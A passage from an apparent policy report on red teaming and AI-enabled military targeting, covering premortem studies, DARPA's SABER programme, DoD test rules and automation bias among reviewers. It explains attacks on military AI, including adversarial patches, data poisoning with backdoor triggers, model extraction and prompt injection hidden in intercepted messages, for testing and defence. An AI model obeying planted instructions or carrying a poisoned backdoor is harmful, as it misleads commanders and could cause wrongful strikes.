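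A red team can influence a decision only if its findings reach the person making it. At Central Command, nobody had to show the red team's alternatives to the decision-makers. Leaders who do hear a red team's findings may still ignore them. Zenko's *Red Team* describes a Federal Aviation Administration team that covertly tested airport security before the attacks of September 2001. The team warned of weaknesses that terrorists could easily exploit, and the agency's leaders ignored it, even though findings from tests of real checkpoints were harder to dismiss as opinion than a forecast about the Afghan army.

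Israeli military intelligence had a devil's advocate unit when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, and the attack still surprised the country. The lesson for red teams depends on what the unit had written, who read it and what they did next. A unit would need better analysts if it missed the threat, or better access to decision-makers if they didn't read its warnings.

### Changing the plan

The evidence is weakest on whether plans change. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four experiments in which 2,345 people predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem, while others imagined success, imagined an unspecified outcome or did no exercise. The premortem lowered confidence, as in the earlier work. But people who did one were no more likely to act to improve their results, for example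 by doing more research or updating a prediction. They also tended to blame the imagined failure on things they could not control, such as the weather or bad luck.

A staff that did this at the river would list fog and enemy luck as causes of failure and leave the plan unchanged. The British version of the premortem may help because it traces each failure to a decision the commander controls, but these experiments did not test it.

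Involving the people who can change the plan is not enough either. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, through a year-long computer game design project. Early in the project, each team held a premortem on its own plan. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies, and one of the main worries was that the game was too complex. Yet few teams simplified their games. The teams had found the flaw themselves and had the power to fix it, so neither bad analysis nor a commander who ignored the findings can explain the result. Perhaps they were attached to their designs or thought they could manage the risk.

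The most encouraging trial for the military involved 52 US Army cadets, who worked in teams on six timed field exercises. They used a premortem for half of the planning and a standard military review for the other half. With the premortem they committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the task. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether criticism leads to a better result. But a field exercise for cadets is small, and they were carrying out their own plans, so nobody had to take the findings to a general.

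Central Command's planners faced obstacles that no experiment reproduced. Gerber recalls that even when the planners accepted the red team's points, they had no clear process for writing a formal contingency plan without an explicit order, and no incentive to complicate an already complex planning effort.

### From experiments to a headquarters

The results on finding flaws probably carry over best to real staffs. The engineers in the torpedo experiment were experienced, the plan was technical, and a headquarters could run the same exercise almost unchanged. Real staffs also have more than 45 minutes and can look for evidence.

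Experience may reduce the benefit, however. Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier trial with 24 people in which the analysis of competing hypotheses reduced bias only among those with no experience as analysts, partly because the experienced analysts were less biased to begin with. In another case, Army intelligence officers resisted the method even after training and repeated instructions to use it.

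The results on listening are harder to apply to a military staff. Nemeth's volunteers had no careers at stake and had only just seen the problem. A division's planners may have worked on their plan for weeks, under a commander who writes their appraisals. This probably makes them harder to persuade than the volunteers, and less willing to dissent sincerely. One advantage of a headquarters is that the commander can order the staff to look at the plan again.

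Dhami and colleagues argue that real intelligence problems are messier than their puzzle, so a method that failed on an easy problem is unlikely to help on a hard one. This is plausible, but I would not give it much weight, because writing everything down in a table may help more when reports are scattered and contradictory than when someone has already listed all 12 clues.

### Delay, friction and wargames

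The most common objection to red teams is that they slow planning down. Gerber replies that discovering a mistake during the operation is far worse, but this holds only for mistakes that the team would find and the commander would act on. The evidence on speed is mixed. Premortems did not slow the cadets down. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complex planning task using either a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also offer a counter-proposal. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to write their plans.

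The acceptable delay depends on the time available. A division with two weeks to prepare can easily fit in a day's review. If the enemy's bridging units are two days from the river, that review would use up half the time, and the staff would do better to spend an hour on a premortem.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run premortems in government, warn that participants can use one to water down a strategy or to drag out the process in a futile effort to remove all risk. They add that a plan with very little risk may have little or no upside. A red team that makes a plan more cautious has therefore not necessarily improved it.

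A second objection is that constant challenge will damage cooperation among the planners. Gerber answers that a red team supports the commander by making sure confidence in the plan comes from tested assumptions. Nemeth's work suggests the problem is harder, because sincere dissent seems to work best but is also the kind that makes colleagues dislike each other. A commander who wants the benefit of dissent probably has to put up with some friction. Gerber seems to agree, and writes of red teams that "irritation was the point".

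Others say that wargames already do what a red team would do. Gerber considers both necessary, because a wargame takes a plan's assumptions as given. If the division's staff set up their wargame map from the AI tool's picture, for example, the enemy's main force would start at the northern bend, and the plan could succeed in every round without anyone asking whether that force was really there.

### A written reason for every rejection

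The complaint Gerber takes most seriously is that red teams find problems and nothing changes, which Gerber blames on the planning system. Gerber's remedy is a rule that a staff must present red-team findings and record why it rejects any. Gerber models the rule on Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysis. By Gerber's account, the directive's 2015 revision requires analysts to identify their core assumptions, present credible alternatives and document why they set those alternatives aside.

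In the division, one entry might state that nobody has checked the tool's picture of the southern woods, and that the staff rejected a patrol because the only platoon it could send was guarding the ammunition route. The commander could then decide whether guarding the route mattered more. Without the entry, the commander might never learn that there was a choice. The entry could also name an event that would reopen the question, such as a report of bridging equipment moving south.

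The rule would help most with the second step, getting the finding to the commander, and less with the third. An intelligence analyst can add an alternative to a report in a paragraph, but a planner who accepts one may need more troops and a second plan. Central Command's planners had no order to write contingency plans, and recording their reasons would not have given them one. The rule would work better if the commander had to answer each serious finding by ordering a change, ordering a contingency plan or accepting the risk by name.

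Written reasons can also become a formality if a busy staff fills the record with stock phrases. Gerber quotes the research institute Data & Society, which observed in 2024 that organisations often "enroll red teaming for optics". Gerber gives no figures on whether intelligence analysis improved after the directive changed.

Miller and Rosenblum, by contrast, keep no written record. They worry that the results of a premortem, or even the fact that one took place, could leak to the press or Congress and weaken support for the strategy. That concern is serious for a national strategy that depends on public backing, but much less so for a division's river plan, which is already secret and will be out of date within weeks. The division can keep a record and restrict who sees it.

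Gerber's other proposals concern when to question a plan and who should do it. Every planner would get some training, though beginners might get only a two-hour module. Forecasts could prompt a review, for example when an ally's forces looked weaker than the plan assumed. Commands that plan continuously for high-stakes conflicts, such as European Command and Indo-Pacific Command, would have permanent red teams, while Africa Command and Space Command might need only outside reviews. Gerber also wants the Pentagon to study which arrangement works best, which is sensible because so little has been measured.

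### Red teams below the division

In the Army War College's journal, Oren proposes putting trained red-team members in divisions, brigades (about 5,000 soldiers) and battalions (about 600). He argues that these headquarters also make plans with hidden assumptions, and that their commanders have to decide quickly under stress. He would restore the Army's red-team course and attach the qualification to existing jobs, such as plans officer and operations officer, so that the Army would not need more people.

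Oren's evidence consists of doctrine, interviews and history. A retired brigadier general told him that expert red-team analysis had helped the 7th Infantry Division plan its part in the 1989 invasion of Panama. Oren also credits red-team thinking for the deception before the Normandy landings, when Allied planners worked out how German leaders saw them and invented an army to fit that view. Both operations succeeded, but they had many other advantages, and neither case shows what would have happened without the red-team work. Oren also claims that red teams could have prevented the Army from misreading the enemy in Iraq, but that case does not show what would have happened with them.

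Oren counts 61 mentions of red teaming in the Marine Corps planning manual and ten in the Army's. If Marine staffs do use red teams more, researchers may be able to run a better test of whether red teaming changes decisions. They could give Marine and Army staffs the same exercise, with flaws planted in the plan, and count how many flaws each staff found, reported and fixed.

The small number of red-team positions limits what the Army could do in the meantime. Suppose a division has four brigades with five battalions each, which makes 25 headquarters. Putting one trained person in each would take 25 people, and a team of six in each would take 150, well over half of the 235 red-team positions that Oren found in the entire Army. A battalion could therefore expect at most one trained officer, who would have other duties and would often be criticising a plan they had helped to write. The division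 could keep the one full team for the plans that matter most and send it to a brigade when that brigade's plan depended on something new, such as the AI tool.

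## How a technical red team attacks an AI-enabled system

To learn how well its AI tool would withstand an enemy's attacks, the division needs a technical red team to attack the tool in controlled conditions and record what happens. Good results in ordinary trials give the commander very little evidence of how the tool will behave under attack. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on bringing civilian research into defence, goes further and claims that validating a model only in normal conditions provides no such evidence. This is slightly too strong, since a model that fails in normal conditions is unlikely to do better under attack.

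### From authorisation to retest

Before the work starts, the official responsible for the system authorises it and agrees rules with the team on what the team may and may not touch and who can halt the test. The rules also define what is being tested. For example, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the solicitation for the agency's programme on attacking military AI, allows a team to break into a self-driving vehicle's computer and alter its AI model so that the vehicle steers badly. The team may not take over the steering directly, which would test the vehicle's ordinary computer security rather than its AI.

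The next step is to write a threat model, which describes the goals, knowledge, equipment and available time of the enemy that the team will imitate. An enemy with paint and camouflage nets requires a different test from one with a spy in the developer's office. If the threat model is wrong, even a skilled team may end up testing an attack that no enemy would attempt.

The threat model determines how much access the team gets at the start. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists four levels. In a white-box test, the team sees everything, including the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. In a gray-box test, it has part of this information. In a black-box test, it can usually only give the model inputs and look at the outputs, and in a hidden-box test it generally can't do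 even that. A team with more access can find more weaknesses in the same amount of time, but restricting access gives a better idea of what an outsider could do. However, a failed hidden-box attack doesn't show that the system would be safe if the enemy later captured a working copy.

DARPA distinguishes the attack vector, which is the team's way into the system, from the attack effect, which is the error or breakdown that the team causes in the AI. A vector might be a printed pattern, a hacked database or a jammed sensor, and the team often has to chain several steps together to get from the vector to the effect. The team normally imitates an enemy only later in testing. In the Pentagon's standard sequence for cybersecurity tests, testers look for weaknesses together with the system's owners before they carry out a realistic attack. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective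 Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a set of slides by the Army officer who manages the programme, showed that the equivalent sequence for AI stopped after testers had looked for vulnerabilities in isolation and included no realistic attack.

The team records every attempt, including the failures, along with the conditions and the version of the model. It then traces how any effect on the model would affect the mission. When a classifier mistakes a truck for a bus, the error matters only if it would have changed what somebody did.

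The system's developers usually make the repairs. SABER's red team will share what it learns with them, although DARPA has excluded work on defences from the programme. Repairing an AI model often means retraining it, which can change how the model handles inputs unrelated to the attack. A proper retest therefore includes the original attack, variations on it, and a check that the model still does its normal job.

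### What AI adds to the attack surface

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an enemy could interfere with it. AI enlarges this surface because a model learns its behaviour from data and responds to sensor input, so an enemy may be able to change what the model does without breaking into any computer.

Evasion means altering a deployed model's input so that it gives a wrong output. Besides decoys and camouflage, an enemy can use an adversarial patch, which is a pattern designed to mislead a model. The patch may look meaningless to a person, but it can hide a real vehicle from the model or make the model report one that isn't there. According to *SABER*, DARPA's public page for the programme of that name, researchers showed as early as 2014 that they could manipulate AI if they controlled its input.

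Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that the model fails later. The model may become less accurate overall, or it may acquire a backdoor, which means it works normally until a particular trigger appears. Ordinary tests could miss a flaw like the one in DARPA's solicitation, which describes a poisoned model that performs well on test ranges but badly in one environment.

Extraction means obtaining information about the model or its training data, either by stealing files or by studying the model's answers. It does no immediate damage, but an enemy who knows how a model works can design better camouflage against it, and the training data may reveal what a force has been watching.

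Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. A model receives its instructions and the material it is given to read as the same kind of text, and it can mistake one for the other. If an enemy plants instructions in a message or document, the model may leave a report out of a summary or bias a draft plan. If the model can operate other software, it may take an action that no user requested. A headquarters can hardly keep enemy text away from its language models, because collecting such text is part of its intelligence staff's job.

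Bastian's slides mark eight points where an enemy could attack a typical system. Four come before the data reach any model: the surroundings, the sensors, the link from the sensors, and the database. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complained that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model".

### SABER: attacking AI outside the laboratory

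DARPA set up SABER to find out which of these attacks would work on a battlefield. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, where researchers tend to attack single images, with direct control of the model's input and full access to its weights. A real enemy has to obtain the weights somehow, and a patch on the ground has to keep working as the camera moves, the distance changes and the sun causes glare.

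DARPA therefore treats the laboratory results as an upper bound on how well the attacks work. That is probably right for attacks on a model alone, but laboratory studies mostly leave out the sensors, databases and data links, and an enemy who can reach those may do better than the studies suggest. The results could therefore overstate or understate the danger, which fits DARPA's conclusion that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

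The programme combines physical, electronic, cyber and AI attacks. Physical attacks change the scene that a sensor observes. Electronic attacks use emissions to disrupt or mislead the sensor. Cyber attacks get into the computers, and AI attacks exploit the way a model learns or classifies. The methods can support each other. For example, information from a cyber intrusion could help the team design a more effective physical pattern. According to Bastian, no earlier work had combined all four.

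DARPA planned the work in four stages over 24 months.

| Months | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Preparation |
| 5–13 | Attacks on a self-driving ground vehicle |
| 14–22 | Attacks on an autonomous rotary-wing drone |
| 23–24 | Final documents and review |

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week each, in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. The team starts with existing tools to set a baseline, then adds new ones. For ground vehicles, the developers try to raise the vehicle's average speed across rough terrain while the red team tries to lower it. For aircraft, the main measure is the share of reconnaissance or strike missions that fail.

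The programme scores the red team with a formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the three θs are weights that add to 1. If the weights are equal, the vehicle keeps 80 percent of its speed under attack, and time and cost are each 0.5, the score is 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

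DARPA wants the score to rise 40 percent above the baseline, to 2.33, by the last experiment. The team could achieve this by slowing the vehicle to 29 percent of its normal speed for the same time and money, or by leaving it at 80 percent and roughly halving the time and cost. A commander relying on the vehicle would want to know which had happened, so the separate figures will be more useful than the score.

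SABER began later than November 2025, when DARPA had expected to start. SAM Daily's award notice, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), dates BAE Systems' $3.9 million contract to 1 February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that BAE's work would cover all four kinds of attack. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

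If the 24 months run from February, the ground-vehicle exercise began around June 2026 and will end around February 2027. No results appear to be public yet. The programme operates at the Secret level and DARPA reviews any publication in advance, so some results may never become public.

Even good results would apply only partly to a headquarters. DARPA chose vehicles and drones that a force could deploy within one to three years. It left out language models and cyber attacks on command-and-control nodes, and concentrated on discriminative AI, which interprets or labels data, rather than generative AI. What the team learns about hiding a truck from a drone's camera could well apply to a tool that searches drone video for trucks. It would be much less useful for understanding how a wrong label spreads through a merged display and gets past 20 reviewers. DARPA does plan to count the effect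 on decisions by a human "on the loop", but supervising one drone is a different job from approving 50 nominations a day.

The two test systems are also a small sample. The department had reported 378 AI uses by February, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency.

Bastian justified the focus partly by pointing out that companies already red-team generative AI and pay little attention to older kinds of machine learning on the battlefield. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves a gap in the testing of generative AI for military use. *RedPhys* (2026), which presents a platform for testing models that deal with the physical world, notes that tests of chatbots look for harmful content such as toxic text or misinformation. A staff officer is more worried that a polite, well-written summary has left out a crucial report.

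### What DoD Manual 5000.101 requires

Since December 2024, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has set rules for attacking AI in tests. It covers operational testing, in which independent testers try a system in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which examines whether a system survives attack and whether a weapon does the intended damage. Despite its name, live-fire testing includes cyber and electronic attack.

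Live-fire testers of AI must include the counter-AI techniques of data poisoning, evasion, extraction and interrogation (querying a system to get information out of it). They must also consider the larger attack surface that the data, the model and the sensors create. The glossary defines extraction too loosely, as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which describes the ordinary use of most AI tools rather than an attack. A tester who followed this definition literally could meet the requirement without trying to steal anything.

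The manual's guidance on test data is stronger. The independent test set must share no items with the training data, and the testers must keep it from the developers. It must also resemble real operations, contain unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs. Programme managers must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, so the testers should start out knowing far more than most enemies would.

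The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Its procedures concentrate on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because testing methods are most mature there. They therefore cover the part of the division's tool that spots vehicles, but not the language model that drafts courses of action. (The manual does, however, give hallucinations, a typical fault of generative AI, as an example of what test plans should account for.) Testers are still free to test a language model, but the manual doesn't give them a required set of attacks.

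The department promised to update the manual when methods for the excluded types mature, but it does not seem to have done so. The official list of manuals from the department, now called the Department of War, is *DoW Manuals & Publications*. It has entries as recent as July 2026 and still shows the manual with its original date and no change. In February 2026 the department issued a separate manual on cyber testing during development for all of its systems (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). This testing may catch some weaknesses in the computers that run language models, but the new manual did not change the exclusion.

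Operational testers also have to examine how people and the system work together. In plain language, the manual gives them these questions.

- What tasks will the people and the system perform, and what might stop them?
- Is the system easy to use, how fast does it respond, and how much work can it handle?
- How often does it do its task correctly, and how often does it do something unintended?
- Can users predict and interpret its actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was designed for?
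- Do users have confidence in it, and can they interpret its decisions?
- Can they recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission?
- Do they have adequate instructions and support?
- Do the people and the system work effectively as a team?

These questions cover much more than attacks on the model. The question about unexpected behaviour is directly relevant to the division's claim that its reviewers catch the tool's errors. Testers could answer this question by slipping 50 known false targets into a day's nominations and counting how many the reviewers reject.

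The question about confidence is weaker, because users can be confident in a system that doesn't deserve it. Reviewers with strong automation bias would probably score well on it. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for tests during development, sets a better standard, calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's reliability. It also recommends giving the results to the people who write the concept for using the system while they can still change it.

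### What failed attacks can prove

Red teams often summarise their work as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the effect the attacker wanted. If a classifier misses 40 of 100 camouflaged trucks, the rate is 40 percent. The figure means little unless the team also measures how often the system fails without an attack. If the same classifier misses 10 percent of trucks in plain view, the camouflage accounts for only 30 of those 40 percentage points.

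Some researchers build this correction into the definition. *SABER* (2026), which describes an attack on robot-control models and is unrelated to DARPA's programme, calculates the rate as the share of tasks the robot completes normally minus the share it completes under attack. Two teams could report 40 and 30 percent for the same experiment, so a commander should ask which definition they used.

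Failed attacks are harder to interpret. Suppose that each attack has the same true probability p of success and that the attacks are independent. The chance that n attacks all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set this chance equal to 5 percent and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This value of p is the 95 percent upper bound, which is about 1 percent after 300 failed attacks. A team would need about 3,000 failures in a row to bring it down to 0.1 percent.

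If an attack's true success rate is 1 percent, an enemy who makes 300 attempts has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Whether that matters depends on the attack. An extra decoy on the target list wastes one shell, but a single change to the database could affect every later nomination.

The bound also assumes that the enemy's attacks are random draws from the same collection that the red team sampled. A real enemy breaks this assumption by watching what fails, changing the method and repeating whatever works.

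Suppose that the red team's 300 attempts consisted of ten decoy designs, each tried 30 times, and that a design either always fools the model or never does. The 300 attempts then count as only ten trials, so the upper bound on the share of designs that work is about 26 percent. The enemy needs to find only one working design to fool the model every time.

In its targets for SABER, DARPA expects the same red team to become 40 percent more effective against the same kind of vehicle within an exercise. If the team failed 300 times in the first month, the bound calculated from those failures would be little help in predicting what it could do in the ninth. The defenders also retrain the model, and each time they do, the earlier results are for a model that nobody uses any more.

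A successful attack is much easier to interpret than a failed one. It proves that the weakness existed in that version of the system and under those conditions, no matter how many other attempts failed.

### An attack on the division's tool

Suppose the division gets a technical red team for two weeks before moving to the river. The official responsible for the tool authorises attacks on a copy that is not connected to the artillery. The rules allow the team to alter the scene, the sensor feeds and the messages that the tool reads, and name an officer who can stop the test. The threat model is an enemy that wants to bring its trucks and guns to the river without losing them. The enemy has nets, decoys and jammers, and knows that the division listens to its radios, but has no spy at the developer. The team works without inside knowledge of the model in the first week and with some of the developer's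 documents in the second.

The red team first measures a baseline by parking 200 trucks and guns in a training area. The tool makes 189 nominations, of which 180 are real targets. In the manual's terms, the tool's precision (the share of nominations that are correct) is 95 percent, and its recall (the share of real targets it finds) is 90 percent. The division had been quoting only the precision.

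Then the team covers the vehicles with nets and sets out 100 decoys. The tool now makes 169 nominations: 120 real vehicles, 40 decoys and the same nine mistakes as before. Precision has fallen to 71 percent and recall to 60 percent. An officer who tracked only the number of nominations would see a small drop, from 189 to 169, and might attribute it to the weather.

The team also hides misleading instructions in 50 simulated intercepts, and the language model that drafts courses of action follows none of them. Dividing three by 50 gives an upper bound of 6 percent on how often the model would follow such instructions, but only for the kinds the team tried. The team should report how varied its attempts were, since 50 versions of one sentence would be much weaker evidence.

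The developers retrain the classifier on pictures of vehicles under nets, and in the retest it finds 170 of the 200. When the team switches to a net with a different pattern, the classifier finds 130. The developers have mostly taught it to recognise one net. The commander should plan on something closer to the second result, because the enemy will choose the net.

These results are evidence about two of the division's five claims, that the model classifies correctly and that the enemy cannot manipulate the tool. If the reviewers took part, the team could also measure how well they catch errors by counting how many of the 40 decoys reached the final target list.

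### What the attackers take for granted

The red team defined failure based on the concept of operations, so it measured how many trucks and guns the tool could find. It never put bridging equipment in the training area because nobody asked it to. The developers could fix every weakness the team reported without making the tool better at finding the bridging units.

The team also accepted the division's rules for using the tool. Suppose reviewers took part in the test and rejected most of the decoys when they had 14 minutes for each nomination. If the division later cuts that time to 72 seconds, the reviewers' result will no longer apply, even though the software has not changed. A technical red team looks for weaknesses in the system it has permission to attack, and it may not count a shortage of reviewers as one.

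Finally, the team usually looks for failures that an enemy causes, since its job is to act as the enemy. Testers working under the manual look more widely. They must detect when live data drift away from the training data, and plan for accidentally corrupted data. But even they can only check the tool against information that somebody has. Suppose the enemy left a warehouse last month, refugees moved in, and no unit has reported the change. The red team could spend both weeks attacking the tool without success, and the tool would still nominate the warehouse.

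## How staff rely on AI advice

One of the division's 20 reviewers would have to approve the warehouse as a target before anyone fired on it. Even if the model is good and the plan is sound, some nominations will be wrong, and the reviewers will stop them only if they keep checking the output of a tool that is nearly always right.

### How approval becomes routine

Suppose the first nomination of a shift is a truck under some trees, which the tool has labelled as an enemy ammunition carrier. A reviewer might ask what the truck was if the picture had no label, but is more likely to ask whether it could be an ammunition carrier after seeing one. The answer to that second question is yes, since the truck could be an ammunition carrier. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which people's judgment shifts towards the first answer they see.

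The more targets an AI system nominates, the less time staff also have to question each one. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) imagines human analysts who identify 100 targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. Over a year, the system would generate more than 180 times as many targets, and an army is unlikely to increase its number of reviewers by that much.

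An AI tool's good record makes checking seem pointless. If 97 of every 100 nominations are right, a reviewer who opens the raw video each time will nearly always find that the tool was correct. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people over-relied significantly more on automation that was always highly accurate than on automation whose accuracy varied.

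After a few weeks, reviewers can fall into the habit of approving nominations, because sending one back delays firing and requires an explanation, while approving it takes only a click. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* calls this "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders assume that the machine has already checked the answer.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong output, for example by approving a farm truck as a target because the tool has labelled it an ammunition carrier. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the tool gave no alert, for example by never looking for the bridging units that don't appear on the screen. The warehouse case could involve both errors, if the reviewer approves a wrong nomination partly because the screen shows no warning about refugees and the reviewer assumes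 there are none.

More reviewers would help staff avoid following wrong advice (commission errors) but would do little to help them notice what the AI left out (omission errors), since all the reviewers would be looking at the same list. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this problem the "triage trap" and argues that an AI-enabled workflow can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there was a choice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, similarly argue that these tools structure a decision before any human is involved.

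People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. At the river, this mistake would let real trucks and guns through.

### What the experiments found

The baseline for recent work is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer each. In most rounds they then received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

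People who knew least about AI switched to its answer about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People also switched more often in the harder rounds, so a staff might rely on its AI tool most when the situation is least clear. Switching was not always a mistake, since the average participant had got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, little better than tossing a coin, and had good reason to want help.

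In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The results below come from the five easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's answer against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
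| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures are more useful for commission errors, because people can make these errors only in rounds where the advice is wrong. They account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The cadets still did much better than the public. Their training may be the reason, but the experiment can't show this because people weren't randomly assigned to West Point and the public took the survey three years earlier.

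The figure for rejecting correct advice is doubtful. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The study counts 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who kept a correct answer in such a round would count as having rejected good advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a cleaner method that considers only cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. Among these cases, over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that people switch to, and under-reliance is the share of correct ones that they reject.

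The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a human. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the "tested" adviser in this experiment was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were trusting a label. That is sensible if the label is true, and at the river it would be true only if somebody had tested the tool in similar conditions.

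The largest military sample comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross used a close replica of a real targeting tool. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) posted in *AI for Military Support*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and strong evidence of algorithm aversion. According to Shereshevsky, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI tool, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference.

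This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a machine. But the comparison measures how willing people are to approve a strike, and those who approve fewer strikes have not necessarily rejected the bad recommendations. Detailed explanations could also increase approval of bad recommendations if they sound convincing.

A smaller experiment did measure whether decisions were right. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed each of 81 Australian officer cadets 12 short videos of a person approaching friendly troops and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some videos had correct labels like those of an AI tool, some had incorrect ones, and others had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to the decisions. The researchers had warned the cadets that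 labels could be wrong, and the cadets could see for themselves whether the person held a rifle or a camera. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

Senior officers' trust in AI seems to depend on how well it performs. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at two US war colleges to rate their trust in imaginary military AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It is reasonable to trust more precise systems more, but the study measured what officers say about a system rather than how closely they check it.

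Together, the experiments show that automation bias is not inevitable and that trained people may resist it better than the public. They are much less informative about how a reviewer would behave in the third week of a battle. In the aircraft task, half the advice was wrong and people committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas the division's reviewers see the tool's answer first and it is nearly always right. The aircraft task also did not test omission errors.

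### Why a better tool can let more errors through

The effect of lower vigilance is easy to calculate. The numbers in this example are invented.

wrong approvals = nominations × error rate × (1 − share caught)

In the division's original case, 5 percent of 1,000 daily nominations were wrong, and reviewers caught four in five of those errors. Suppose the developers reduce the error rate to 3 percent.

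| Error rate | Share caught | Wrong approvals a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10 |
| 3% | 80% | 6 |
| 3% | 50% | 15 |
| 3% | 20% | 24 |

The better tool reduces wrong approvals only if the reviewers still catch more than two-thirds of its errors. If its good record makes them relax and they catch only half, the division approves more wrong targets than before.

The share of errors that reviewers catch also depends on how much time they have. The 20 reviewers have a total of 240 hours a day, or 14.4 minutes for each nomination. Suppose a thorough check, with the raw video and a second source, takes 30 minutes and catches 80 percent of errors, while a one-minute glance catches 20 percent. The reviewers would have time for about 460 thorough checks and 540 glances. They would catch about 48 percent of the errors and miss about 16 a day, even if nobody was lazy or biased. At the Army's hoped-for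 pace of 1,000 decisions an hour, nearly every check would be a glance, and the reviewers would miss about 24 errors an hour.

Staff could save the thorough checks for nominations in which the tool has low confidence. This would help catch some errors, but not those the tool makes with high confidence.

Reviewers catch obvious errors more easily than plausible ones. If the tool labels a fishing boat as a tank, the reviewer can see the mistake in the picture. If it labels a farm truck as an enemy vehicle on a road that enemy convoys use, the label fits everything else on the screen, and the reviewer would need outside evidence to notice the mistake. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin observe that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false outputs. An enemy who builds decoys will also try to make them plausible.

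Suppose that 10 of the 30 daily errors are obvious and 20 are plausible, and that reviewers catch nine of the obvious ones and six of the plausible ones. They catch half of all errors and wrongly approve the other 15. If the developers then eliminate all the obvious errors, the error rate falls by a third, from 3 to 2 percent, but wrong approvals fall only from 15 to 14. Reviewers now catch 30 percent of errors instead of 50 percent, although they are working as carefully as before.

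The formula also leaves out good nominations that reviewers reject. A staff that rejects one in ten of the 970 correct nominations each day loses 97 real targets. A commander who measures only wrong approvals could reduce them to zero by rejecting everything, so the division has to count both wrong approvals and wrong rejections.

### Patriot and Aegis

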